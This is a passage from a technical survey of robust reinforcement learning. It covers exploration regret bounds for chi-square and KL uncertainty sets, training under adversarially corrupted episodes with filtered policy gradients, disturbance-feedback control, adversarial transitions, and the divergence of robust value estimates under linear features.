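Ghosh and colleagues argue that rarely visited states cause no trouble with chi-square and KL sets, which exclude transitions that are impossible in training, and that an agent can explore without fail states or a coverage condition. Their algorithm repeats the following steps in every episode:

1. For each step, state and action, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies observed so far.
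2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes an optimistic Q-value: the reward, plus the lowest mean of the next optimistic value over the uncertainty set around the estimate, plus a bonus. It caps the result at $H$.
3. It also computes a pessimistic Q-value, from which it subtracts the bonus. The gap between the two helps to set the size of the chi-square bonus.
4. It takes the actions with the highest optimistic Q-values for one episode in the training environment and adds the observed transitions to its data.

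For KL sets the bonus is

$$\frac{2cH}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N\,\hat p_{\min}}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt K},$$

where $N$ counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state and step, $\hat p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero estimated probability, $L$ is a logarithmic term and $c$ is a constant. The chi-square bonus also shrinks as $N$ grows, but it depends on the variance of the next value.

In an ordinary problem, an optimistic plan either earns its predicted return or takes the agent to the poorly known states whose bonuses raised the prediction, and the new data then correct the estimate. In a robust problem, this correction can fail because the optimistic value includes bonuses at states that the plan reaches in the worst-case model, while the data come from states that it reaches in training. If the agent never sees a broken machine in training, the bonuses for both repairs stay at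 their maximum.

Ghosh and colleagues give these bounds on the number of observed transitions, with $p_{\min}$ as the smallest nonzero transition probability:

$$\text{chi-square: } \frac{H^5(1+\sigma)SA}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{KL: } \frac{H^5e^{2H^2}SA}{p_{\min}\,\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The corresponding regret bounds are $\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}$ for chi-square and $\sqrt{H^4e^{2H^2}SAK/(p_{\min}\sigma^2)}$ for KL. The stated lower bounds match in the chi-square case and lack only the exponential factor in the KL case. The KL match is doubtful because the summary table has $p_{\min}$ in the denominator, while the theorem and its proof sketch have $1-p_{\min}$. For $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the first form makes the regret bound ten times larger, while the second barely changes it.

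### A chain that the chi-square bound misses

The chi-square bound as stated cannot hold for every problem. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and a transition has two equally likely outcomes. The chi-square distance from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(1,0)$ is 1, so the adversary can make either outcome certain.

The next example is a chain of 60 such transitions, in episodes of 120 steps. At each transition, the agent either moves on with no reward or drops out into a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode. At the end of the chain, it chooses between two actions, one leading to a state that gives a reward of ½ per step and the other to a state that gives none. In the worst case the agent always reaches the end, so its choice there determines whether the robust value is 29.5 or 0.

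In training, the agent reaches the end once in $2^{60}$ episodes, or about $10^{18}$. For an error of 1, the chi-square bound is about $5 \times 10^{10}$ episodes. Ordinary constants and logarithmic factors are too small to account for the difference, which grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The problem doesn't show up in the published lower bound because the hard examples used there contain only one random transition, so the adversary's changes cannot build up over several steps.

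With a small radius and a short episode, the effect is mild. In a chi-square problem, if a policy reaches a state with probability $Q$ under its worst-case model, then it reaches that state in training with probability at least

$$\frac{Q^2}{(1+\sigma)^H}.$$

This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because each step multiplies the mean square of the ratio between worst-case and training probabilities by at most $1+\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.05$ and $H = 40$, a state with a worst-case probability of ½ has a probability of at least 3.6% in training. An agent can explore such a problem because the radius and horizon are small, but chi-square sets do not avoid the difficulty in general.

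### The factor exp(2H²)

The exponential factor in the KL bound is enormous even for very short episodes:

| Steps per episode, $H$ | $e^{2H^2}$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 3,000 |
| 3 | about 66 million |
| 5 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 40 | about $10^{1390}$ |

Regret is at most $H$ per episode, so a regret bound over $K$ episodes is informative only if it is below $HK$. With five steps per episode, ten states, two actions, and $p_{\min}$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.1, the KL bound falls below $HK$ only after more than $10^{27}$ episodes.

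In *ORVIT*, the published version of their work, Ghosh, Atia and Wang argue that the exponential term reflects real difficulty rather than a loose proof. They compare it with an earlier bound for recorded data that contains $e^H$, but $e^H$ is only about 148 when $H = 5$.

Some exponential growth comes from the problem itself. In their 2026 analysis of KL sets, Wang and colleagues use the fact that the adversary can make a transition of probability $p$ certain once the radius reaches $\log(1/p)$. At radius $\sigma$, a chain of $m$ transitions with probability $e^{-\sigma}$ each is therefore certain in the worst case but has probability $e^{-\sigma m}$ in training. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the end of a five-step chain is only 1.6 times rarer in training than in the worst case, and the end of a 40-step chain is about 55 times rarer. The regret bound of He and colleagues for KL sets has no exponential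 in $H$, although it needs a bounded visitation ratio. Most of the factor $e^{2H^2}$ therefore probably comes from the proof.

### The Gambler's problem and Frozen Lake

In the Gambler's problem, a player bets on flips of a biased coin until the money reaches a target or runs out. Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on this problem with a target of 20 and on the 4×4 Frozen Lake, with episodes of at most 40 or 80 steps. The radius was 0.05 for chi-square sets and 0.1 for KL sets. They compared the algorithm with ORBIT and with UCB-VI, an ordinary optimistic method, over about 2,000 episodes and averaged the results of ten runs.

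The new algorithm had lower robust regret than UCB-VI in every setting, and its advantage grew with episode length. It also needed fewer episodes than either comparison algorithm to reach a given accuracy. The researchers scored every policy by its robust value, which tests robustness better than running the learned policy in an unperturbed game.

The tasks hardly test exploration of rare states, though. They are small, the radii limit how far state visits in the worst case can differ from those in training, and the agent can't recover from the worst outcomes, which are running out of money or falling into a hole. A harder test would include a state that the agent rarely reaches in training but can recover from.

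The experiments also cannot have used the KL bonus with a constant near 1. For Frozen Lake with 40 steps, $c = 1$ and a failure probability of 0.1, the bonus would still be at least about 100 after 2,000 visits. The algorithm caps Q-values at 40, so every action would look equally good throughout training. Anyone who uses the method has to tune the bonus, and the regret theorem may not cover the tuned version.

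### Larger problems and caution that fades

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, December 2025), by the same group, extends optimism to problems too large for a table. The agent fits a value function together with the dual variables that describe the worst case, such as $\eta$ in the total variation formula. It keeps all value functions that fit its data well enough and acts on the most optimistic one, instead of adding a bonus to each state and action. Its regret grows more slowly than $K$ and depends on a measure of complexity called the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension, not on the number of states and actions.

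The method assumes that the uncertainty set contains no transition that is impossible in training. Chi-square and KL sets always satisfy this, while total variation sets need a further assumption. But in the chain above, every transition on the way to the end is possible in training, and the agent still almost never reaches it. Researchers still rely on stronger conditions. For example, *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) assumes either fail states or a bounded ratio between worst-case and training visits.

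Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, object that bonuses are largest early in training, so an optimistic agent may take its greatest risks when it knows least. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and values each action at a chosen quantile of the resulting next values. A low quantile makes the agent cautious, and a high one encourages exploration. The quantile starts low and rises during training, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried.

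For the original machine, suppose the agent starts with every breakage rate equally likely and plans with the 90th percentile of the rate. After 10 fast steps without a breakdown, that percentile is about 19%, so the agent runs the machine slowly. It would need about 340 such steps before the percentile fell below 0.67%, the threshold below which running fast is better. If the agent stayed cautious, it would never collect those steps, so the quantile has to rise.

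The regret after $T$ steps, averaged over the initial distribution, is of order $\sqrt T$, both against the best policy for the true environment and against the best robust policy. This robust policy protects only against errors from limited data, not against changes in the environment after training. The agent learns in the environment where it will be used, so the set of plausible models shrinks as it collects data.

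### Which methods store a model

Most of the algorithms with a robust regret bound are model-based. The tabular methods of Lu, He, Ghosh and their colleagues store estimated transition probabilities for every step, state and action. The method of Song and colleagues stores a distribution over the transition probabilities.

| Method | Set | Condition | What the agent stores | Robust regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
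| Lu and colleagues | total variation | vanishing minimal value | transition table | $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\sigma\}H^2SAK}$ |
| He and colleagues | total variation | bounded $C_{vr}$ | transition table | $\sqrt{C_{vr}S^3AH^4K}$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues, tabular | chi-square | none stated, but the chain is a counterexample | transition table | $\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues, function approximation | several | no transitions that are impossible in training | value functions and dual variables | grows more slowly than $K$ |
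| Jiao and Li | total variation | fixed behaviour policy that covers everything | Q-table and thresholds | no bound |

Ordinary Q-learning can explore with only a table of Q-values. With a bonus added to each update, its regret is at most about $\sqrt{SAH^5K}$, a 2018 result that Chen and colleagues credit to Jin and colleagues. No one seems to have published a counterpart for total variation, chi-square or KL sets. The function approximation method comes closest, since it needs no transition table, but it searches over whole value functions instead of correcting one entry at a time. Jiao and Li's resampling update would be a natural starting point for total variation sets, but its analysis assumes a fixed behaviour policy, and an optimistic agent keeps changing its policy.

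If the contamination sets have the same radius $R$ everywhere and the minimal value is zero, the robust problem is equivalent to the ordinary one with a discount factor of $1-R$, so the ordinary result is enough. Q-learning with bonuses can solve this problem without a transition table, and its regret bound is also a robust regret bound. In the repairable machine, the minimal value is not zero, so the agent still cannot learn which repair to use.

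## When the adversary acts during learning

In the methods described so far, the agent trains on honest samples from the nominal model, and the adversary exists only in the calculation of the worst case. An opponent may also disturb the training itself, unlike the simulated opponents that designers train on purpose. What the agent can still achieve depends on what the opponent controls and on the benchmark. Robust regret, which measures the agent against an imagined adversary, is not the benchmark in any of these cases:

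| What the opponent does during learning | Benchmark for the agent |
|---|---|
| rewrites rewards and next states in a share ε of the episodes | the best policy for the clean environment |
| pushes the state at every step | the best fixed policy of a certain class, under the same pushes |
| picks new transition probabilities for every episode | the best fixed policy in hindsight, for the same sequence of transition probabilities |

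### Corrupted episodes

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary that knows the environment and the learning algorithm, watches every step, and can replace any reward and next state after seeing them. Its only limit is that it can corrupt at most $\varepsilon K$ of $K$ episodes. A chatbot that learns from its users faces a similar adversary when a malicious user controls an entire conversation.

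Against this adversary, every algorithm has an environment in which, with probability at least ¼, it fails to find a policy within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best one, however many episodes it observes. To see why, take $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent's first action leads either to a good state that pays 1 per step forever or to a bad state that pays nothing. Action B reaches the good state with probability 0.5. Action A reaches it with probability 0.49 in one environment and 0.51 in another.

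In the 0.49 environment, about 490 of 1,000 tries of action A end in the good state. The adversary changes about 20 of the other outcomes so that the data look as if they came from the 0.51 environment. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and choosing the wrong action lowers its chance of a future worth about 100 by one percentage point, an expected loss of about 1. More data do not help because the adversary's budget grows with the number of episodes. The probability of ¼ arises because the adversary's budget covers the changes it needs at least half the time, and the agent then picks the wrong action at least half the time in one of the two environments.

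### Filtering the episodes

The filtered policy gradient of Zhang and colleagues builds on the natural policy gradient, which turns policy improvement into a series of regressions. The policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of known features. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for many episodes. From each, it records one state-action pair and an estimate of that pair's Q-value.
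2. It fits weights $w$ so that $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ predicts these estimates.
3. It adds a multiple of $w$ to $\theta$, which makes actions with high predicted values more likely.

A corrupted episode adds only one bad data point to the regression in this procedure. If the adversary's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, bad points can't move the fit far, and the ordinary natural policy gradient finds a policy with an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. But if the adversary can report a reward of minus one million, a single episode can ruin the fit.

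The filtered version therefore replaces ordinary regression with SEVER, a robust method that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019. SEVER fits the weights and computes how strongly and in which direction each data point pulls on the fit. It then finds the direction in which these pulls vary most and scores each point by the squared deviation of its pull from the average along that direction. If the average score is too high, SEVER draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score, drops every point above it and fits again. With this filter, the error is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ even if the fake rewards are unbounded.

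The agent does not need to know $\varepsilon$, though $\varepsilon$ must stay below a fixed constant. The other assumptions are more demanding. The Q-function of every policy must be linear in the features, and clean rewards must have bounded variance. The agent must also be able to start episodes from a distribution that covers the states the best policy visits, because the method does not explore. A variant that explores has a much weaker guarantee, of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$ for $d$ features.

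The guarantees also say little about long horizons. For a table and bounded rewards, the bound on the error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{A\kappa\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^5}},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\kappa$ measures how badly the starting distribution covers the best policy's states. With two actions, $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this falls below 100, the largest possible error, only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in two million. The lower bound for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is just 0.5, so there is a huge range in which nobody knows what an agent can achieve.

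In experiments the filter worked much better than this. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots on six tasks while an adversary corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. TRPO, a standard policy gradient method, failed completely on all six, while the filtered version performed about as well as TRPO without an attack. In a separate test with a factor of 100, a running robot trained with TRPO learned to run backwards. On the hardest task, TRPO withstood factors of up to 4, which fits the result for bounded rewards. But the attack changed only rewards, and the researchers tuned only its size. Large fake rewards are the easiest for the filter to detect, so the experiments don't show how well it would handle subtle changes to the next states.

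### Disturbances at every step

An opponent that interferes all the time leaves no clean episodes to recover. Ghai, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Online Nonstochastic Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider a state $x_t$ that moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t) + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ a bounded disturbance that an adversary may choose, such as a gust of wind. Their agent adds a correction to the action of an existing policy:

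$$u_t = \pi_{\text{base}}(x_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{h} M_i\,\hat w_{t-i}.$$

Here $\hat w_{t-i}$ is an estimate of an earlier disturbance. The agent learns the matrices $M_i$ while it acts, by adding a little random noise to its actions and shifting the matrices towards noise that preceded high rewards.

Reacting to disturbances instead of states makes the learning problem easier. Suppose a drone's position follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, starting at $x_1 = 0$, and the agent wants to stay near zero. If it uses $u_t = m\,w_{t-1}$, with no correction at the first step, its position is

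$$x_{t+1} = w_t + (1+m)(w_1 + \dots + w_{t-1}).$$

This is linear in $m$. If the reward is minus the squared distance from zero, it is concave in $m$, so small uphill steps lead to the best value. That value is $m=-1$, which cancels every gust except the latest. If the agent instead reacts to its position with $u_t = -k\,x_t$, the position includes each gust $w_i$ multiplied by $(1-k)^{t-i}$. The reward is then a polynomial of high degree in $k$, which need not be concave.

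### Estimating a disturbance without a model

The agent doesn't know $f$, so it can't calculate the disturbance by subtracting the expected next state from the observed one. Ghai and colleagues propose three ways to estimate it instead. The most direct uses a simulator and takes the difference between the real next state and the simulated one. If the simulator's error is at most $\delta$, the estimate's error is also at most $\delta$.

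Another uses value functions. The agent treats each coordinate of the state as an artificial reward and learns the values $V$ and $Q$ of the base policy for it. The estimate is the surprise after each step:

$$\hat w_t = x_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - Q(x_t,u_t).$$

For the drone with base policy $u = -x/2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $V(x)$ is about $1.98x$, and the surprise equals $1.96\,w_t$. The constant factor is harmless because the agent can learn a correspondingly smaller $m$.

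The remaining method estimates how the ordinary value function's prediction error changes with the action. It multiplies the error by the random noise in the action, so the estimate is correct only on average and can vary a lot.

For linear dynamics, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{d_u d_{\min}}\,T^{3/4}$, where $d_u$ is the action dimension and $d_{\min}$ is the smaller of the state and action dimensions. The bound therefore stops growing with the state dimension once that exceeds the action dimension. The bound on the average gap to the best disturbance-based policy shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem also assumes concave rewards, a base policy that keeps the system stable, and estimates that are a fixed, invertible linear transformation of the true disturbances.

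In a nonlinear system, the effect of a gust depends on where the drone was and what it has done since, so the position is no longer linear in $m$ and the value-based surprise is no longer a fixed multiple of the disturbance. Ghai and colleagues describe the learning problem for general dynamics as provably intractable.

They nevertheless tested the method on three simulated walking robots, adding random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the state at every step. The simulator-based and value-based estimates improved on DDPG, the standard method that supplied the base policy. The noisier third estimate generally did not help, and in some other tests the correction made little difference. The noise was random, so these experiments do not test the method against an adversary. Unlike worst-case training, the method trains the base policy in the ordinary way, so the agent does not give up reward in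 advance to guard against disturbances that may never come.

### Transitions that change between episodes

If the rewards can change completely from one episode to the next but the transition probabilities stay fixed, the agent can still learn well, with regret that grows like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves bounds that shrink when the rewards change little, assuming the transition probabilities are known. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) allows them to be unknown, though they must still be the same in every episode.

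Changing transitions can hide all progress from the agent. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives an example with two states that works like a combination lock. One state is "good" and the other "bad", and the environment randomly reassigns these roles at every step of every episode. The agent stays in the good state only if it takes the correct action at every step. Because the roles keep changing, the agent learns nothing from seeing the state. It can learn only from the reward at the end, which is slightly higher on average after a fully correct sequence. With two actions and 20 steps, the agent has to find one sequence among about a million, and the reward doesn't show whether a failed sequence was partly correct.

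For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, this idea gives a regret lower bound of order $\sqrt{A^H S K}$, extending the bound of order $\sqrt{2^H K}$ from *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020). If the learner saw the full transition probabilities after each episode, the exponential factor would disappear. If it also saw all the rewards, regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}$ would be possible. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that even then the problem is computationally at least as hard as learning parities from noisy data, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

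The benchmark in these bounds is the best policy that looks only at the current state. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory helps here, as it does when a fixed parameter is unknown. In its example, the environment alternates between two sets of transition probabilities over five episodes. The last decision is always made in the same state, but the correct action depends on which set is in use. A policy without memory gets it wrong in at least two of the five episodes, while one that remembers the previous state is always right.

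Their algorithm's regret is measured against policies that use the whole history of an episode. The algorithm keeps an estimate for each possible trajectory and divides each observed outcome by the probability with which the policy chose those actions. This makes the estimates nearly unbiased without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The regret is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H K}$, which grows more slowly than $K$ even if every episode is different, and a matching lower bound means that no algorithm can do substantially better. But with ten states per step, two actions and 20 steps, $(SA)^H$ is about $10^{26}$. In the worst case, regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of episodes until that number exceeds $10^{26}$.

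### When the changes are limited

Guarantees become more useful if the transitions stay close to some fixed model. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure the total change by

$$C = \min_{P'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\big\|P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)-P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where the maximum runs over the states possible at step $h$. A breakage rate that is 2% in every episode gives $C = 0$, because $P'$ can have the same rate. If the rate alternates between 0 and 2%, the best $P'$ has a rate of 1%, and each step adds 0.02.

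The regret is of order $\sqrt K + C$, and the agent doesn't need to know $C$ in advance. Several copies of the algorithm run with different guesses of $C$, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. But this order leaves out large factors. When $C$ is known, the second term is about $H S^4 A\,C$, where $S$ counts the states of all steps together. With just ten states and two actions, this term exceeds the largest possible regret, $HK$, once the average change per episode is above 1/20,000.

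Earlier work on corruption used the best policy for the uncorrupted model as the benchmark, which suits faults that will be gone after training. Jin and colleagues instead score every policy in the changed environments, which makes sense if the changes are real. Research on non-stationary environments uses a harder benchmark, a sequence of policies that may change over time.

A bound based on $C$ also becomes useless if a single step is completely unpredictable in every episode, such as the passage through one vulnerable router in a network. Schlisselberg and colleagues handle this by treating the outcome of the vulnerable step as a condition. Given that outcome, the probabilities of everything else stay the same across episodes, so the agent can learn them. If $\Lambda$ of the $H$ steps are vulnerable, the main term of the regret is

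$$H\sqrt{S^{2\Lambda+1}A^{\Lambda+1}K},$$

which is exponential only in the number of vulnerable steps. For the example with ten states, two actions and 20 steps, one vulnerable step gives a bound that becomes informative after about 250,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The agent has to know which steps are vulnerable. Otherwise, the regret has an extra term that grows like $K^{2/3}$.

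### A robust agent with corrupted data

Planning for the worst case after deployment does not protect an agent from bad training data. Suppose the machine breaks in 1% of fast steps during training, and the designer expects that rate to rise by at most half a percentage point after deployment. With clean data, the robust agent plans for a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, running fast is worth about 40, so the agent runs the machine slowly and earns 60.

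Now suppose each training episode for high speed is a single fast step with a working machine. An adversary reports "working" whenever the machine breaks, which corrupts about 1% of these episodes. The agent sees no breakdowns, so its uncertainty set covers breakdown rates from 0 to 0.5%. It calculates a robust value of about 67 and runs the machine fast. In deployment it earns about 50, even if the machine is identical to the one in training. The agent solved the robust problem correctly, but its uncertainty set was built around the wrong nominal model.

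A larger radius can help if the set allows new outcomes. Adding 0.01 to a total variation radius of 0.005 brings the 1.5% rate back into the set, and the agent runs the machine slowly again. No radius would be large enough for a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler set, because these sets cannot add unseen outcomes. The adversary can also concentrate its changes on one speed. If only one training episode in ten tests the high speed, corrupting 1% of all episodes can change 10% of the results for that speed, so the total variation radius has to grow by 0.1. If only one episode in a hundred tests it, corrupting the same 1% can change every result for that speed.

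## When the table no longer fits: approximating robust values

The tabular methods store at least one number for every state-action pair. Suppose a delivery robot has six distance sensors and rounds each reading to one of 20 levels. This gives $20^6$, or 64 million, states. With four actions, the Q-table has 256 million entries and takes up about a gigabyte. Two more sensors would increase that to about 410 gigabytes.

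Training time becomes the limit before memory does, because a table entry changes only when the robot tries that action in that state. At 1,000 steps per second and with perfectly even visits, the robot needs three days to try every state-action pair once with six sensors, and more than three years with eight. For the six-sensor table, the smallest visit share $\mu_{\min}$ is at most one in 256 million. Wang and Zou's bound for contamination sets therefore rises from $10^{13}$ transitions for a table with 1,000 entries to at least $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ for this one.

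Their update also needs the lowest value over all states at every step. With a table, a partly sorted list makes it possible to find this value quickly, but the list no longer helps when states share parameters, because a single update can then change all 64 million values.

### One set of weights for all states

Linear value approximation describes each state by a short list of features $\phi(s)$ and estimates its value as a weighted sum, $V_\theta(s) = \phi(s)\cdot\theta$. With 50 features, the robot learns 50 weights instead of 64 million values. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, ordinary temporal-difference learning changes the weights by

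$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V_\theta(s') - V_\theta(s)\big]\phi(s).$$

What the agent learns in one state now carries over to similar states, including ones it has never visited. In a robust problem, this can make the weights grow without limit.

Suppose a robot stands either one or two metres from its charger, and its only feature is that distance. The two estimated values are then $\theta$ and $2\theta$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. In training the robot almost always stays at one metre, but the adversary can send it to two metres with probability 0.1. If $\theta$ is $-1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robust target at one metre is

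$$0.99\,\big(0.9\cdot(-1) + 0.1\cdot(-2)\big) = -1.089.$$

The agent lowers $\theta$ towards this target. Doing so lowers the value at two metres twice as fast, so the next target is lower still. With a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ reaches about $-7{,}000$ after 1,000 updates. Ordinary learning would use a target of $0.99\,\theta$, and $\theta$ would shrink to zero.

Each update at the other state, two metres, reduces the error by pulling the weight back a little, and the weight stays bounded if the robot spends more than about 69% of its steps there. The robot would exceed that share in the worst-case model, because the adversary would soon send it to two metres and keep it there. But the training data come from the nominal model, where the robot is hardly ever at two metres.

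In ordinary off-policy learning, the agent can correct such a mismatch by giving more weight to actions that are underrepresented in its data. Wang and Zou point out that the agent can't do this here because it doesn't know the transition probabilities.

The contraction argument for the robust Bellman equation fails for the same reason. An exact update shrinks the largest error over all states, but fitting the result with features minimises an average squared error weighted towards frequently visited states. Together, the two steps can enlarge the error, as in the charger example. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, note that earlier researchers constructed an example in which robust updates with linear features diverge.

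### An early remedy and its price

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, split the worst case into an ordinary average, which the agent can sample, and the adversary's change to it:

$$\min_{q}\sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') = \sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') + \min_{x\in U}\sum_{s'} x(s')v(s').$$

Here $x = q - p$ is the change in the probabilities. The set $U$ of allowed changes depends on $p$, because no probability may fall below zero. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, Roy and colleagues dropped that restriction and used a larger proxy set.

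The proxy can make value estimates diverge. Suppose the designer of the machine example lets the adversary shift two percentage points of probability both at high speed and once the machine is broken. A broken machine stays broken, so the true set contains nothing worse. The proxy set, however, contains an invalid distribution with a probability of $-2\%$ for working and $102\%$ for broken. If a working machine is worth 60, the value of a broken one follows the update $v \leftarrow 0.99\,(1.02\,v - 1.2)$. Starting from the correct value of zero, it falls to about $-200$ after 100 rounds and keeps falling.

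For tables, Roy and colleagues therefore require $\gamma(1+\beta) < 1$, where $\beta$ is how far the proxy set extends beyond the true one, measured as a sum of absolute differences in probability. The machine example, with $\beta = 0.04$, fails this condition when $\gamma = 0.99$, because $\beta$ must then be below about 0.01. Even when the condition holds, the error bound can be large if $\gamma(1+\beta)$ is close to 1. The relative error of the limit is at most $\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\beta))$. For $\beta = 0.005$, this bound is about 5% with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 98% with $\gamma = 0.99$.

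Linear features also require some $\alpha < 1$ such that $\gamma\,q(s') \le \alpha\,p(s')$ for every allowed distribution $q$ and every next state $s'$, where $p$ describes the training data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the adversary can then raise a breakage rate of 2% to at most 2.02%. If the proxy set differs from the true one, the convergence theorem also needs $\alpha^2 + \gamma^2\beta^2 < \tfrac12$. Summing the first inequality over all next states gives $\gamma \le \alpha$, so the two conditions together require a discount factor below 0.71, a planning horizon of less than four steps.

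According to Li and colleagues, later work showed that conditions of this type can fail for chi-square and similar sets regardless of the discount factor. An adversary choosing from such a set can make a rare outcome many times more likely. The proposed alternatives restrict the size of the uncertainty set to the order of $1-\gamma$.

### Robust gradient temporal-difference learning

Gradient methods avoid the runaway weight by descending on a fixed measure of error instead of chasing a moving target. Roy and colleagues defined such a measure for their proxy sets. Wang and Zou developed the approach for contamination sets, where no proxy is necessary. For a given policy $\pi$, the robust update of a value function is

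$$(T_\pi V)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma(1-R)V(s')\big] + \gamma R\min_x V(x).$$

The result usually isn't a weighted sum of the features, so the agent projects it back to the closest function that is. The projected error measures how far these two steps move the current estimate:

$$J(\theta) = \big\|\Pi T_\pi V_\theta - V_\theta\big\|_\mu^2,$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection and the norm weights each state by how often the policy visits it. In the charger example, the two steps turn a negative weight $\theta$ into about $1.089\,\theta$, so $J$ is about $(0.089\,\theta)^2$. Moving downhill on this function leads back to zero.

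The minimum over states makes $J$ hard to differentiate, because its slope jumps when a different state becomes the worst. Wang and Zou smooth it with a log-sum-exp, which in terms of rewards is

$$m_\varrho(V) = -\frac{1}{\varrho}\log\sum_x e^{-\varrho V(x)}.$$

For the values 10, 6 and 0, this gives $-0.003$ with $\varrho = 1$ and $-6.5$ with $\varrho = 0.1$. The smoothing changes the robust value function by at most $\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\log S}{\varrho}$, not counting any error from the features. For the robot with 64 million states, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, $\varrho$ has to be at least about 180 to keep this bound below 1.

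Another difficulty is that the gradient of $J$ contains a product of averages over transitions, and a single transition cannot give independent estimates of both factors. The agent therefore learns a second set of weights $\omega$ that tracks one of them. With the surprise $\delta = r + \gamma(1-R)V_\theta(s') + \gamma R\,m_\varrho(V_\theta) - V_\theta(s)$, the updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\omega &\leftarrow \omega + \beta\,\big(\delta - \phi(s)\cdot\omega\big)\,\phi(s),\\
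\theta &\leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Big(\delta\,\phi(s) - \gamma\big[(1-R)\phi(s') + R\,\nabla m_\varrho(V_\theta)\big]\,\big(\phi(s)\cdot\omega\big)\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size. $\omega$ is meant to adapt quickly while $\theta$ moves slowly, but the theorem's best rate comes from making both step sizes of order $1/\sqrt T$ for a run of $T$ steps. The expected squared gradient of $J$ is then of order $\log T/\sqrt T$, for any discount factor below 1. Halving the length of the gradient takes about 16 times as many steps, or slightly more because of the logarithm.

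A small gradient means only that the weights are near a stationary point. Because of the adversary's term, $J$ can have several local minima, and the method may stop at one where the error is still large. Each step also sums over all states to compute $m_\varrho$, so the robot would have to compute 64 million exponentials per transition.

Most importantly, the method only evaluates a given policy. It learns state values, which the agent can't use to compare actions unless it also knows where each action leads. The method can serve as the critic in an actor-critic method, but its theorem gives no guarantee about the best policy.

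Wang and Zou tested it on the 4×4 Frozen Lake, again training in a game that sometimes moved the agent to a random cell. They ran the robust and ordinary methods 30 times each and calculated the squared gradient of $J$ for the unperturbed game. The robust method converged much faster and varied less between runs. Under the largest mismatch, the ordinary method appeared to diverge. The comparison is biased towards the robust method if $J$ includes the adversary's term, as in the paper's definition, because the ordinary method minimises a different function. It also doesn't measure how accurate the learned values were.

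### Robust Q-learning with linear features

*Convergence of Distributionally Robust Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) proves a result about the learned policy itself, for total variation sets and any discount factor below 1. The agent learns from a single trajectory and approximates the Q-function as $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$. It also needs the threshold $\eta$ from the total variation formula for every state and action. A table of thresholds would be as large as a Q-table, so the agent approximates them as $\psi(s,a)\cdot\nu$, using a second list of features $\psi$.

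Training proceeds in rounds of $K$ transitions:

1. The agent freezes a copy of $\theta$, clips the resulting values to the possible range from $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and finds the lowest one. Call these values $\hat V$.
2. After each transition, it adjusts $\nu$. If $\hat V(s')$ is above the threshold, it raises the threshold in proportion to $1-\sigma$. Otherwise it lowers it in proportion to $\sigma$. A short ramp replaces the abrupt switch between the two.
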